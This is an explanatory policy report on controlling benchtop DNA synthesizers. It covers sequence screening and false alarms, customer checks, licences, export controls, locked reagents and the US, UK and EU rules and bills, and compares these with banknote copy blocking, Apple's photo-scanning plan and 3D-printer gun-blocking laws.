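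Shorter sequences make the problem worse because they are more likely to match something by chance. Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues (2026), in *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*, report that moving from 200 bases to 50 raised the share of flagged sequences by about two percentage points. In the example laboratory, that would mean 40 more halts a week. Gemler and colleagues think suppliers may be able to afford to review 1% to 5% of gene orders, but probably not the same share of short pieces, which sell for far less and come in much larger numbers.

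A mail-order company has staff to resolve flagged orders. When NIST ordered fragments of viral DNA in 2025 for work on diagnostic tests, the supplier followed up on nine of the twelve orders before providing the sequences.

An offline machine has no one to review the sequences it flags. A researcher whose sequence is refused can give up on it or order it by mail and wait for delivery, a delay the machine was meant to avoid. The laboratory could let its own staff override the machine, but nearly all the alarms they saw would be false, and they might soon approve flagged sequences without checking them. Laird and colleagues warn of similar fatigue among professional screeners.

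Even with more accurate software, someone would still have to decide. Baum and colleagues ran SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes. Every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none of the denials was a chance match. Most of the customers were presumably doing legitimate research. At the same rate, the laboratory in the example would get about eight refusals a week.

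SecureDNA settles many of these cases in advance. For example, a laboratory developing a poultry vaccine can ask its institution's biosafety officer for permission to work with avian influenza. The officer signs a digital exemption token, which lets members of the laboratory make the approved sequences on a benchtop machine after confirming their identity with a physical security key or a one-time code. When someone uses the exemption, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department. The officer can also issue a one-time token if a harmless design triggers an alarm.

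Letting an officer grant exemptions gives the decision to someone who knows the laboratory and its work. But an exemption switches off screening for the sequences it covers, so the officer has to be sure who is asking and why.

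## Can licences and locked reagents control who uses the machine?

Licences and locked reagents can limit who uses a synthesizer, but they reveal very little about what an approved user makes with it. They restrict people and supplies, so nobody has to inspect the user's sequences. A drug company that refuses to show its designs to a screener can still prove that it is a drug company, which makes these controls useful where privacy matters.

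Published guidance and proposals contain five controls of this kind. Locked reagents, the last in the table, are chemical supplies that a machine accepts only from its manufacturer or an approved seller.

| Control | Who checks | When | What the check can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | The maker or its distributor | Before the sale | Whether the buyer is a real organisation with a plausible need | Later users, and insiders with bad intentions |
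| Licence | A government or certifying body | On application and at renewal | Whether the applicant meets one common standard | Misuse after approval |
| User account | The laboratory, sometimes the maker | At each log-in | Who is running the machine | What an approved user intends |
| Registration of resale | The maker or a government agency | When the owner reports a transfer | Who has the machine now | Sales that nobody reports |
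| Locked reagents | The maker or an approved seller | At each purchase of supplies | Who is still running the machine, and roughly how much | What the machine makes |

### Checking the buyer

The most detailed American advice on these checks is the US health department's voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (HHS, 2023). It is stricter about machines than about DNA. A mail-order DNA company needs to establish that a customer has a legitimate use only when an order contains a sequence of concern, but a machine's maker should do so for every buyer and also ask whether the equipment suits the buyer's needs. This difference makes sense because nobody knows at the time of sale what the machine will make over the following years.

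The maker can ask for a research plan, grant numbers, a list of publications or the name of a biosafety officer. HHS advises companies to focus on professional information and avoid violating anyone's privacy. If the answers leave doubts, the maker should refuse the sale and contact the FBI.

Britain's equivalent is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). It calls for the buyer's name and address, a statement of purpose and at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication history or a VAT number. A VAT number shows that a business is registered for tax, but not whether it does biology. A low minimum lets young companies without publications buy a machine, but it also makes the check easier to pass dishonestly.

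Even a thorough check may miss someone who intends misuse but has the training and facilities to work with dangerous pathogens. That person may look exactly like a legitimate researcher, and may work at a legitimate institution. Carter calls this limit critical. It means customer screening is much better at stopping outsiders than insiders.

A couple of Carter's interviewees thought the new machines were so risky that they should never become established on the market. One idea was to subsidise central suppliers, or have governments offer researchers very cheap DNA, so that few laboratories would want a machine. Most interviewees preferred to extend the checks that mail-order companies already make.

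### Licences to own or operate

Carter expects makers to screen buyers inconsistently if left to themselves. Under a licensing system, a government or an independent certifier would apply one standard to all buyers, and makers would ask to see a buyer's licence before selling. The Arms Control Association supports the idea.

A licence to own a machine would naturally go to an institution, and a licence to operate one to a person. The difference matters in a shared laboratory, where one owner may have dozens of users. The issuer could withdraw either licence or let it expire, whereas a check at the time of sale happens only once. Even after a licence was withdrawn, the machine would remain usable until someone closed the accounts, cut off the supplies or took it away.

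In 2023 no organisation offered such a licence, and there was no consensus on what makes a user legitimate. Carter also warned that scientists might object to needing permission for products they think should be readily available.

IFP proposes different levels of checking, which would spare most laboratories a lot of paperwork. Every customer would go through an identity check and a comparison with government watch lists. Only customers who intend to make sequences of concern would also have to explain their purpose and get permission from a biosafety authority. But a dishonest buyer would claim to need only harmless sequences, so the lighter level is safe only if the machine also screens the sequences its users request.

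British law already regulates some of the materials a synthesizer might produce. Anyone who holds certain animal pathogens, or genetic material that could produce them, needs a licence from the Health and Safety Executive. Anyone who plans to use a benchtop machine to make pathogenic sequences from another official list must first notify the Home Office, and breaking the law behind that list is punishable by up to five years in prison. These rules give honest laboratories clear duties and the police grounds to act. But they depend on what someone makes or keeps, whereas a licence for the machine would apply before anyone had made anything.

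### Export controls

Selling a synthesizer abroad can already require a licence. The US Commerce Control List covers automated machines that can make DNA longer than 1,500 bases (entry 2B352.j) and related design software (2D352). The Australia Group, in which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons, has a matching entry on its list. Its guidelines call for a specific licence when a listed machine leaves the group's territory, and sometimes when it moves between members. A government, rather than a company that wants the sale, then decides whether the foreign buyer is acceptable.

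Export controls apply only to international transfers. A company in Boston can sell a machine to a buyer in Chicago without an export licence, however long the DNA it makes. The length threshold also leaves out much of the present market, including DNA Script's machine, which makes DNA far shorter than the threshold. The controls will matter more if machines that make gene-length DNA arrive around 2028, as the forecasters expected.

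IFP doubts that countries follow the Australia Group's guidelines consistently, because the group cannot enforce them. Companies can also break export rules unintentionally. Telesis Bio, which makes a benchtop machine that assembles DNA, found in late 2021 that distributors and resellers had sold some of its products into embargoed countries. In a 2022 filing, it described these sales as potential violations and said that neither it nor some of its resellers had adequate procedures to prevent them. It responded in part by permanently ending support for its machines in sanctioned countries. Telesis Bio failed to stop these sales even though its own distributors were involved, and a maker will usually know much less about what a private owner does with an old machine.

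### Accounts on a shared machine

Once a machine is installed, HHS asks the institution to limit access to people with a legitimate need, for example through validated user accounts. This request also covers machines bought before the guidance.

At many institutions, a central facility runs expensive equipment for everyone. The person logged in may be a technician making DNA for a colleague, so the account may not identify the person who wants it. HHS therefore says the institution should also verify whoever receives a sequence of concern. HHS encourages manufacturers to build machines that record what they produce, which would let an institution trace a suspicious sequence to an account.

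Accounts can keep out visitors, and former employees too if someone closes their accounts. They do little against an approved user with bad intentions, and they are less effective when people share log-ins, as busy people do. Some of Carter's interviewees expected that students and junior researchers might try to get around screening just because it slowed them down. IFP recommends asking for a second proof of identity only when someone orders a known sequence of concern, so that most users would rarely notice the extra step.

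### When a machine changes hands

A laboratory that closes or buys newer equipment may sell its old synthesizer, and the new owner may never have gone through a check. HHS suggests makers ask customers to report such transfers or verify each new user's account themselves. DSIT says users should give notice when a machine gets a new user. The Arms Control Association wants a legal duty to report every sale or transfer to a government agency.

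A register would help investigators trace a machine and remind honest sellers to ask who is buying. However, it relies on the seller to report the sale. If the seller doesn't, and the machine never contacts its maker, the agency has little chance of finding out.

The problem is worst with older machines. People can refurbish them, many companies sell the chemicals for them, and the US policy of November 2026 does not cover them. However, Carter found that they are fairly difficult to run and maintain, which limits the second-hand market somewhat, and that makers often stay in touch with owners to provide repairs.

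Governments also sell used laboratory equipment, and not always carefully. Cathell (2026), in *US government sold off old lab equipment despite biosecurity risk*, reported on October 1 that US agencies had sold equipment that could be used in biological warfare. The story was based on *Public Health Preparedness*, an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit found that HHS and the Department of Agriculture sold 1,316 pieces of unneeded laboratory equipment in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Nine of these, all freeze dryers or mass spectrometers, were on the Commerce Control List. They went to individuals and companies in the United States and Canada, some of which appeared to be resellers.

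The two departments should have told the agency that manages surplus federal property that the nine items were on the list, but they did not. HHS's policy did not mention this duty, and the property system had no standard place to enter the information. Neither department had assessed whether its sales posed a biosecurity risk, partly because they had concentrated on decontaminating the equipment.

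GAO's investigators also went undercover with invented identities, including a nonprofit organisation, and were able to bid on or request equipment of concern, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. Most of the experts GAO consulted identified 16 further types of equipment that could pose a risk but are not on the Commerce Control List. The agencies generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, and HHS had already begun to act on them.

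The audit shows how easily an institution can lose track of equipment it no longer wants. HHS had advised synthesizer makers in 2023 to track their machines from one user to the next, but its own policy did not tell staff to report export-controlled items when they disposed of them. The audit is not evidence that DNA synthesizers are leaving federal laboratories unchecked, because the nine items were less than 1% of the 1,316 and none was a synthesizer.

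GAO had found a similar problem at the Pentagon more than 20 years earlier. It set up a fictitious company and bought surplus biological equipment and protective clothing over the internet for what its draft report called "pennies on the dollar" (*Pentagon sold bio lab gear online*, 2003). According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the company had filed a certificate stating how it would use the goods, and the Pentagon approved it because nothing looked suspicious. GAO also found that some real buyers had resold such equipment abroad. Asking buyers to state their intentions offers little protection unless someone checks the answers.

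### Why reagents attract regulators

A laboratory buys a machine once but has to keep buying supplies. If it keeps a synthesizer for eight years and orders reagents every month, the maker can check the customer once when it sells the machine and 96 more times when it sells the reagents. During any of these checks, the maker might discover that the laboratory has closed, lost its licence or sold the machine to someone else.

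Makers can also use reagent sales to check owners who weren't screened when they got their machines. HHS and DSIT both say that makers should screen anyone who buys reagents that only the maker sells and that have no common use outside its machines, even if the buyer acquired the machine before the guidance existed. This may reveal an unreported second-hand sale when the new owner orders supplies. If the buyer fails the check, the maker can refuse to sell, and the machine will eventually stop working without anyone having to find it.

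Reagent orders reveal more about who has the machine when the reagents have no other common use. Many laboratories buy ordinary chemicals for many purposes, so an order for them reveals little. Someone who orders a cartridge that fits only one machine probably has that machine or is buying for someone who does.

HHS describes a "closed loop system", in which a machine runs only on its manufacturer's reagents, as one possible way for makers to track legitimate use. DSIT encourages this approach. It suits some newer machines because their makers already sell special reagents for commercial reasons. DNA Script's machine, for example, uses proprietary reagents. A closed loop system does not suit older machines whose owners can buy reagents from many sellers.

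Even a perfect lock on reagents would not show what a laboratory makes. DNA consists of the same four building blocks whether it encodes a fluorescent protein or part of a dangerous virus, so the reagent orders would look alike. A sudden rise in purchases might justify a phone call, but a laboratory rushing to develop a vaccine would also buy more. Cutting off supplies is also slow, because the laboratory can keep working until its stock runs out or expires. Locked reagents help keep customer checks up to date, but they cannot replace sequence screening.

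### Objections to locking the supplies

Repeated checks take time, and small laboratories have the least to spare. A large university has a biosafety officer and staff to handle compliance forms, while a start-up may have neither. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies that sell DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, but they also want genetic material to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. These aims could conflict if every cartridge required a new investigation. DSIT's advice to DNA suppliers is a reasonable compromise. It says suppliers should keep the results of the first check, consult them for repeat orders and ask the customer to update the information at least every 18 months.

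Depending on one seller is a more serious problem. A laboratory that has spent $292,000 on a synthesizer could lose the use of it if the manufacturer went out of business or stopped making the reagents. The manufacturer could also raise its prices, because customers couldn't buy the reagents elsewhere. A rule requiring locked reagents would give legal protection to the manufacturer's hold over its customers. Mehta and Hopkins name regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, as a risk in US policy on DNA screening. Manufacturers would have an obvious motive to seek a rule requiring locked reagents.

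Several sellers could share the market if each had to check its customers. IFP proposes a tracking system for reagents, modelled on the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act for medicines. Each time reagents changed hands, the companies would record the date, the sender and the recipient, and authenticate the record with a digital signature or something similar. Sellers could then compete on price while staying in the system. This would cost more to run than a single maker's customer list, but it would answer much of the objection about competition and let laboratories keep working if one supplier failed.

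Repair is harder to reconcile with security. An independent technician needs to open the machine and replace parts, and someone who wants to disable its safeguards may need the same access. HHS encourages makers to protect their machines against physical manipulation, and IFP recommends seals that show when someone has opened the case, with a notice that opening it voids the warranty. An owner far from the nearest service centre might then wait weeks for an authorised repair. Makers could certify outside technicians and check them as they check customers, although a small market might not support many technicians.

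It is also unclear who would enforce these controls. The American and British guidance on reagent checks is voluntary, and a maker that earns money on every cartridge has a financial reason not to examine its regular customers too closely. NTI similarly points out that companies selling only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening that the law does not require. In 2026 an open letter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, asked Congress to make screening mandatory for orders of synthesis equipment as well as DNA. Some members of the gene synthesis industry's own consortium signed it.

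A few of Carter's interviewees suggested making manufacturers liable if someone misused their machines. Liability would give manufacturers a financial reason to turn away doubtful customers, but Carter expected the proposal to be controversial, particularly within the industry. Insurers could also offer better terms to companies that checked their customers carefully.

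## What do governments now require of benchtop synthesizers?

The United States is starting to require that benchtop synthesizers refuse any job an outside screener has not approved, but only when the buyer takes federal money for life sciences research. The requirement takes full effect in October 2027. It does not apply to a laboratory that buys its machine with private money, a gap that two bills in Congress are meant to close. Britain relies mostly on voluntary guidance.

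### The 2024 framework

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the earlier US rules on April 29, 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes them as a condition of federal life sciences funding. Grant recipients were to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, only from companies that followed the framework. Because the duty fell on the buyer, a maker had to comply only if it wanted to sell to grant recipients.

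Companies declared their own compliance. The Department of Energy's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Framework* (2024), which set out wording for the department's own grants, let a company post a statement on its website or send one to the official in charge of the grant. Recipients had to pass the same condition on to any partner that shared the money. The Center for Health Security published a sample statement that makers could adapt. Companies could choose their own screening software, although they were supposed to apply NIST's standards where these existed.

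The framework gave makers until October 13, 2026, to build sequence screening into their machines. According to the Center for Health Security, makers also had to keep track of machines that changed hands and sell proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers. An executive order of May 5, 2025, about a year after the framework's release, required federal agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came 15 months late, by NTI's count, and about three weeks after the screening deadline.

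### What the new policy requires

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on November 5, 2026. It also works through funding, as recipients of federal life sciences money, and the organisations they share it with, will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will keep a public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training organisation CITI Program.

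Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants a synthesizer in November 2027. It picks a maker from the public list, and the maker verifies the customer before selling the machine. Later a researcher enters a sequence of 100 bases. The machine must refuse the job unless a screener verified by NIST authorises it first. The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve. The supplier must keep its screening records and its exchanges with customers for at least eight years.

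This is remote authorisation. The provider in the loop is now mainly the screener, which may have no other connection with the machine's maker.

NIST has the largest job. It will write the standards for screening and for verifying customers, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also red-team screeners and suppliers, testing them as an adversary would.

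| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | A place on a public list, and a screener that NIST has verified |
| Choice of screening tool | Any tool the supplier judges suitable | Only a verified screener |
| Length | Each 200-nucleotide stretch of an order, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
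| What the machine must do | Have the ability to screen, from October 2026 | Refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised |
| Who reports suspicious orders | The supplier | The screener and the supplier |

The most important change for benchtop machines is that a duty to refuse has replaced the requirement to be able to screen. A maker could have met the 2024 wording with on-device screening alone, but NSTM-6 allows that design only as an exception.

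The 50-nucleotide threshold also matters more for these machines than for mail-order genes. A nucleotide is a single unit, or letter, of DNA or RNA. DNA Script's machine makes strands too short to fall under the export controls or the rules Carter proposed, but it can easily make strands longer than 50 nucleotides. Screening such short sequences produces more false alarms.

### Offline use

NSTM-6 allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. NIST could define those conditions strictly, by requiring an outside screener to approve every sequence, with the approval carried in on a hardware token, or loosely, by accepting a list stored on the machine.

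Many buyers would probably prefer a stored list, and if any of them could claim an exception, using one would soon become the normal way to run the machine. NIST could prevent this by asking laboratories to show why they cannot connect and by limiting what they may make offline.

### Penalties and deadlines

A grant recipient that ignores the policy could lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. Under that law, private whistle-blowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so university staff could have a financial reason to report a violation.

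One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities with hundreds of grants will therefore want to know about every synthesizer their departments buy, and many will probably route these purchases through a central office. 王 reported that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers.

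The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, with the last taking effect around October 11, 2027. The schedule is tight because NIST has to write its standards before it can verify any screeners, and suppliers need a verified screener before they can qualify for the list. Under the new rules, a federally funded laboratory would have nowhere to buy a benchtop machine until the list includes at least one company that makes them.

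### Can NIST do the work?

NIST's duties under the policy are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he told reporters that NIST has to do a great deal in a short time without knowing whether the money will come.

NIST already offers companies a monthly screening test, and Mehta and Hopkins recommend building on its benchmarks. That test suits mail-order companies, but a standard for benchtop machines would need to cover shorter fragments and set a much lower limit on false alarms. If the money does not come, the government may have to choose between postponing the deadline and accepting screeners after little testing. Postponing it would do less harm, because a poor screener with official approval would give laboratories and the public false confidence.

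The policy could also change. It calls for a review at least every four years, and a future administration can revise it at any time, as happened to the 2024 framework. A maker that has to redesign a machine around remote authorisation may doubt that the rule will last as long as the product.

### Buyers and machines outside the policy

The policy covers only federally funded buyers, which is a serious gap for benchtop machines in particular because drug companies are among the customers most interested in them. The policy encourages suppliers to apply it to all orders, but NTI points out that it includes no way to make them do so.

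Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen everyone anyway. They might, since designing one machine for all customers could be cheaper than maintaining a second version without screening. But a maker could also build one machine and switch the screening off for private buyers who object. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

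The policy also does not cover machines already in laboratories, as Gronvall objected, and its optional trade-ins and buy-backs may not remove many of them. Makers would have to pay for these offers, and owners who like the privacy of an old machine would have little reason to accept them.

The gap matters less for more capable machines that are not yet on sale. If the forecasters are right about when the first 5,000-base machine will arrive, the new rule will apply to federally funded laboratories nearly a year before they can buy one. Older machines will still make short strands, and Esvelt criticises the 50-nucleotide threshold because it leaves the shortest pieces unscreened even on new machines.

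Gronvall's broader criticism is that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and thinks governments should also spend more on vaccines, hospitals and other preparations for a pandemic, whatever its cause. This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but it counts against NSTM-6 only if screening takes money or attention away from those preparations.

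The public list of approved suppliers also makes it easier for a bad actor to guess which companies might let a dangerous order through, because anyone can see which companies are missing from it. Monrad and colleagues, who welcomed NSTM-6 as a big step, want policies to keep bad actors unsure of this. But a university cannot follow the rule without knowing which suppliers qualify. These two aims will conflict as long as unapproved companies can legally sell to private customers, and only a law that covers every supplier would resolve this.

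### The bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate bill *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would put the duty on the seller. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026. As introduced, it covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA to people in the United States, and anyone who produces and sells or distributes synthesis equipment there, including resellers. It applies regardless of how the buyer pays.

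The Department of Commerce would have one year after the bill became law to write binding rules requiring sellers to screen for sequences of concern and to verify who their customers are and whether they are legitimate. Commerce would keep the list of sequences, use a fast procedure to add new ones provisionally, and review the rules at least every two years. The bill also calls for a way to share information about possible sequences of concern without exposing customers' secrets, so that someone could notice worrying patterns across several companies.

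Auditors would check whether companies had screened orders and customers properly, and would test the companies at random intervals. A company that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The Attorney General could sue violators, and a judge could order them to stop or award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against an organisation. Both limits would rise with inflation.

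The larger sum is less than the price of three of DNA Script's machines. A big supplier could afford it, so the court order is probably the stronger threat. Either one might ruin a small machine maker.

The bill would let sellers offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. The government would also help companies with ambiguous orders if they asked. These provisions would spare small laboratories some of the repeated paperwork that stricter customer checks could bring, but a young company without a record would not qualify for the faster review.

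For benchtop machines, S. 3741 is broader than NSTM-6 but less specific. It would require a maker to have "screening protocols" without stating whether the machine must obtain approval for each job. Commerce could write a rule as strict as NSTM-6, or it could accept on-device screening. The bill also does not address old machines that stay with their owners. It covers resellers, so it might apply to some second-hand sales, but it does not define the term, and a laboratory that sells one used synthesizer may not count as one.

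It is unclear how the bill would fit with NSTM-6. The new rules would replace older, voluntary federal guidelines, but NSTM-6 is compulsory for anyone who accepts the funding. A university could therefore be subject to both, which would be a nuisance unless Commerce and NIST used the same tests and list.

The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Members introduced it with bipartisan support on August 31, 2026, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its official title refers to DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce", whereas the Senate bill defines sellers by their sales to people in the United States. The difference could matter for an American maker that sells only abroad. Export controls would cover such a sale only if the machine made long DNA.

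NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. NTI would apply the rules to every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whether the customer is American or foreign, and would also have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Neither bill had become law when NTI published these recommendations on November 12, 2026. NTI's target is early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

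A narrower bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST to develop technical standards, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. This would give part of NIST's work a basis in law that a new president could not remove by issuing another policy. The bill would not by itself require private buyers or sellers to screen anything.

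Much of the industry wants a broader law. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed rules for the whole market, according to NTI. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support such rules, which would make their cheaper competitors pay for screening too. Mehta and Hopkins still count gridlock in Congress among the main obstacles.

### Rules outside the United States

Neither Britain's voluntary guidance nor its laws on dangerous pathogens and sequences oblige every synthesizer to check every job.

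| Measure | Binding? | Covers equipment? | Must each job be screened? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Yes, for federally funded buyers | Yes, new machines | Yes, by a verified screener, with limited offline use | Federal funders, and courts under the False Claims Act |
| S. 3741, as introduced | It would be, for sellers to US customers | Yes, including sales by resellers | Commerce would decide | Auditors and the Attorney General |
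| UK guidance | No | Yes | No legal duty | Nobody, although separate laws cover dangerous pathogens and sequences |

The European Union and New Zealand are also working on measures. The EU's measure is part of a proposed Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve before it can become binding.

American rules can still influence machines made elsewhere. The French maker DNA Script will have to meet NSTM-6's conditions to sell synthesizers to federally funded American laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins think that such conditions on access to the US market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. They recommend aligning the American rules with international technical standards so that one machine could more easily satisfy several governments. The conditions would work best with makers that need American customers, since a company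 that sells only in countries without binding rules could ignore NSTM-6.

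## What happened when copiers, phones and 3D printers were made to block certain uses?

Many colour copiers and image programs have blocked the copying of protected banknotes for more than twenty years, and most owners never notice. Apple dropped a plan to scan its customers' phones for child abuse images 16 months after announcing it. In 2026 New York and California passed laws to make 3D printers block the printing of guns, but neither restricts sales yet.

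Four conditions help explain why these efforts went so differently. Blocking works best when the forbidden thing is easy to define, only a few companies make the device, the owner gains nothing by disabling the check, and a single failure does little harm. DNA synthesizers meet some of these conditions, and downloaded AI models meet few of them.

### Banknotes

In the early 1990s, the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on the threat that colour copiers and scanners posed to banknotes, according to the trade publication Currency News. The study group grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which now has 36 central banks and note printers as members.

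In 2004 the group introduced its Counterfeit Deterrence System. Central banks embed a digital watermark, developed by the American company Digimarc, in a note's artwork. When someone tries to copy the note, a participating machine or program detects the mark, stops and alerts the user. Manufacturers take part through agreements with the central banks.

The central banks explain what the system is for but not how it works. Even software companies received the detector as a sealed component. Secrecy makes the system harder to evade, but it also means users must trust claims they cannot check. CBCDG states that the system does not track how people use their computers and that independent tests found no effect on privacy. Some graphic designers complained that it would interfere with making lawful pictures of money.

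Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much counterfeiting the system prevents. CBCDG reports that counterfeiting remains low, but banknotes have other protections, and shops and banks check for fakes. The system probably discourages people from trying to copy banknotes on an office copier, but it is unlikely to have much effect on professional counterfeiters with specialised equipment.

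Banknotes are an unusually easy case. Central banks design the notes, so they can add a mark for machines to detect instead of relying on machines to judge whether a picture looks like money. Few enough companies made copiers and popular image software that the central banks could negotiate with them. Hardly any owners need to copy a banknote, so they have little reason to disable the check. Failures are also tolerable. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the overall losses from counterfeiting as generally limited, although people who accept a fake note get no compensation.

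### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo, compare it with a list of fingerprints from child protection organisations, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple scrambled the list so that owners could not read it, and the result could not be decrypted on the phone.

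Apple would be able to read the results only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching images and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Unlike the banknote system, which blocks copying without reporting anyone, Apple's system would not block anything.

Apple said the design protected privacy because the company would learn nothing about most people's photos. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) rejected scanning on users' own devices in general. The group included well-known security researchers such as Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography. They argued that such scanning creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone, gives the police doubtful help, and can fail, be evaded and be abused. Running the scan on the phone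 did not provide the security its supporters claimed, because the phone also holds private notes, messages and family photos.

The hardest objection to answer was that the software could be abused. Software that looks for one set of fingerprints can look for any other, and phone owners cannot read the list of fingerprints. A government could demand that Apple add political images. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. These were real safeguards, but they depended on Apple's ability to resist governments that control its access to large markets.

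Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Known images are fairly easy to define, and Apple controlled both the phone and its software, so the plan had two of banknote detection's advantages. But phone owners gained nothing from the scan and had reason to fear it. Errors could also be serious, since a missed image could leave a child without help and a false match could lead to a terrible accusation.

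The threshold of 30 matches reduced the risk of false accusations but meant ignoring smaller collections. A synthesizer cannot use such a threshold, because a single dangerous sequence may be enough to do harm.

### 3D printers and guns

Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, estimates that the world had about 30,000 3D printers in 2012 and now has more than 3 million (Lieb, 2026, *First-of-its-kind law in New York*). Some printers cost only a few hundred dollars and can make parts for "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers. Federal authorities received about 1,600 privately made crime guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, although these figures do not show how many came from 3D printers.

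New York's law, signed in May 2026, requires something of 3D printers close to what the new federal policy requires of synthesizers. *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked the design and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The state may keep a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with developers of detection software. The library could help someone do harm, as a list of dangerous DNA sequences could, so the state has to guard it.

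A companion provision, New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans the sale or delivery of printers without this technology. Licensed gunsmiths can still buy one if the attorney general approves the purchase in writing.

The ban will start around the middle of 2029 if everyone uses all the time allowed. ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) gives mid-June as the expected date for the law to take effect. A working group of experts has to convene within 90 days of the law taking effect, and then has a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, there will be no ban until they decide that it is.

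California's law, signed on September 26, 2026, is weaker. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard for blocking gun printing. If a standard exists and shows that blocking is feasible, the department has two years to write its own rules, and a sales ban follows one year later. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking. Successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show that legislators removed a firm date for the ban and a provision that made it a crime to disable the block in order to make guns.

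Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard, arguing that reliable detection is impossible. That may be too confident, since Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the bill's June version, reports that committee staff had heard that a standard was expected in 2028. If so, California's ban could begin around 2031.

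A similar bill in Washington State would have applied from July 2027, but BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on March 12, 2026. Twelve days later the governor signed a separate law on ghost guns, according to Everytown's *Washington Governor Signs Landmark Bill to Address Threat of 3D-Printed Ghost Guns* (2026).

The industry is divided. ABC7 New York reported that printer manufacturers helped draft New York's law. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is ready. Decker's association supports the legislation, but Decker said the blocking is "not going to work." MatterHackers, which sells 3D printers, and several aerospace companies opposed California's bill.

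Most of the technical doubts are about how to define a gun part. A printer receives a shape, and many harmless objects have similar shapes. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gave Lieb the examples of pipes and an S-shaped wall hook. The committee's staff could not find a performance standard for such software, and they expected the software to stop some harmless jobs and miss some guns. If each of the world's 3 million printers ran one harmless job a week, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would stop 3,000 jobs a week, and each one would give an honest owner a reason to want the check removed.

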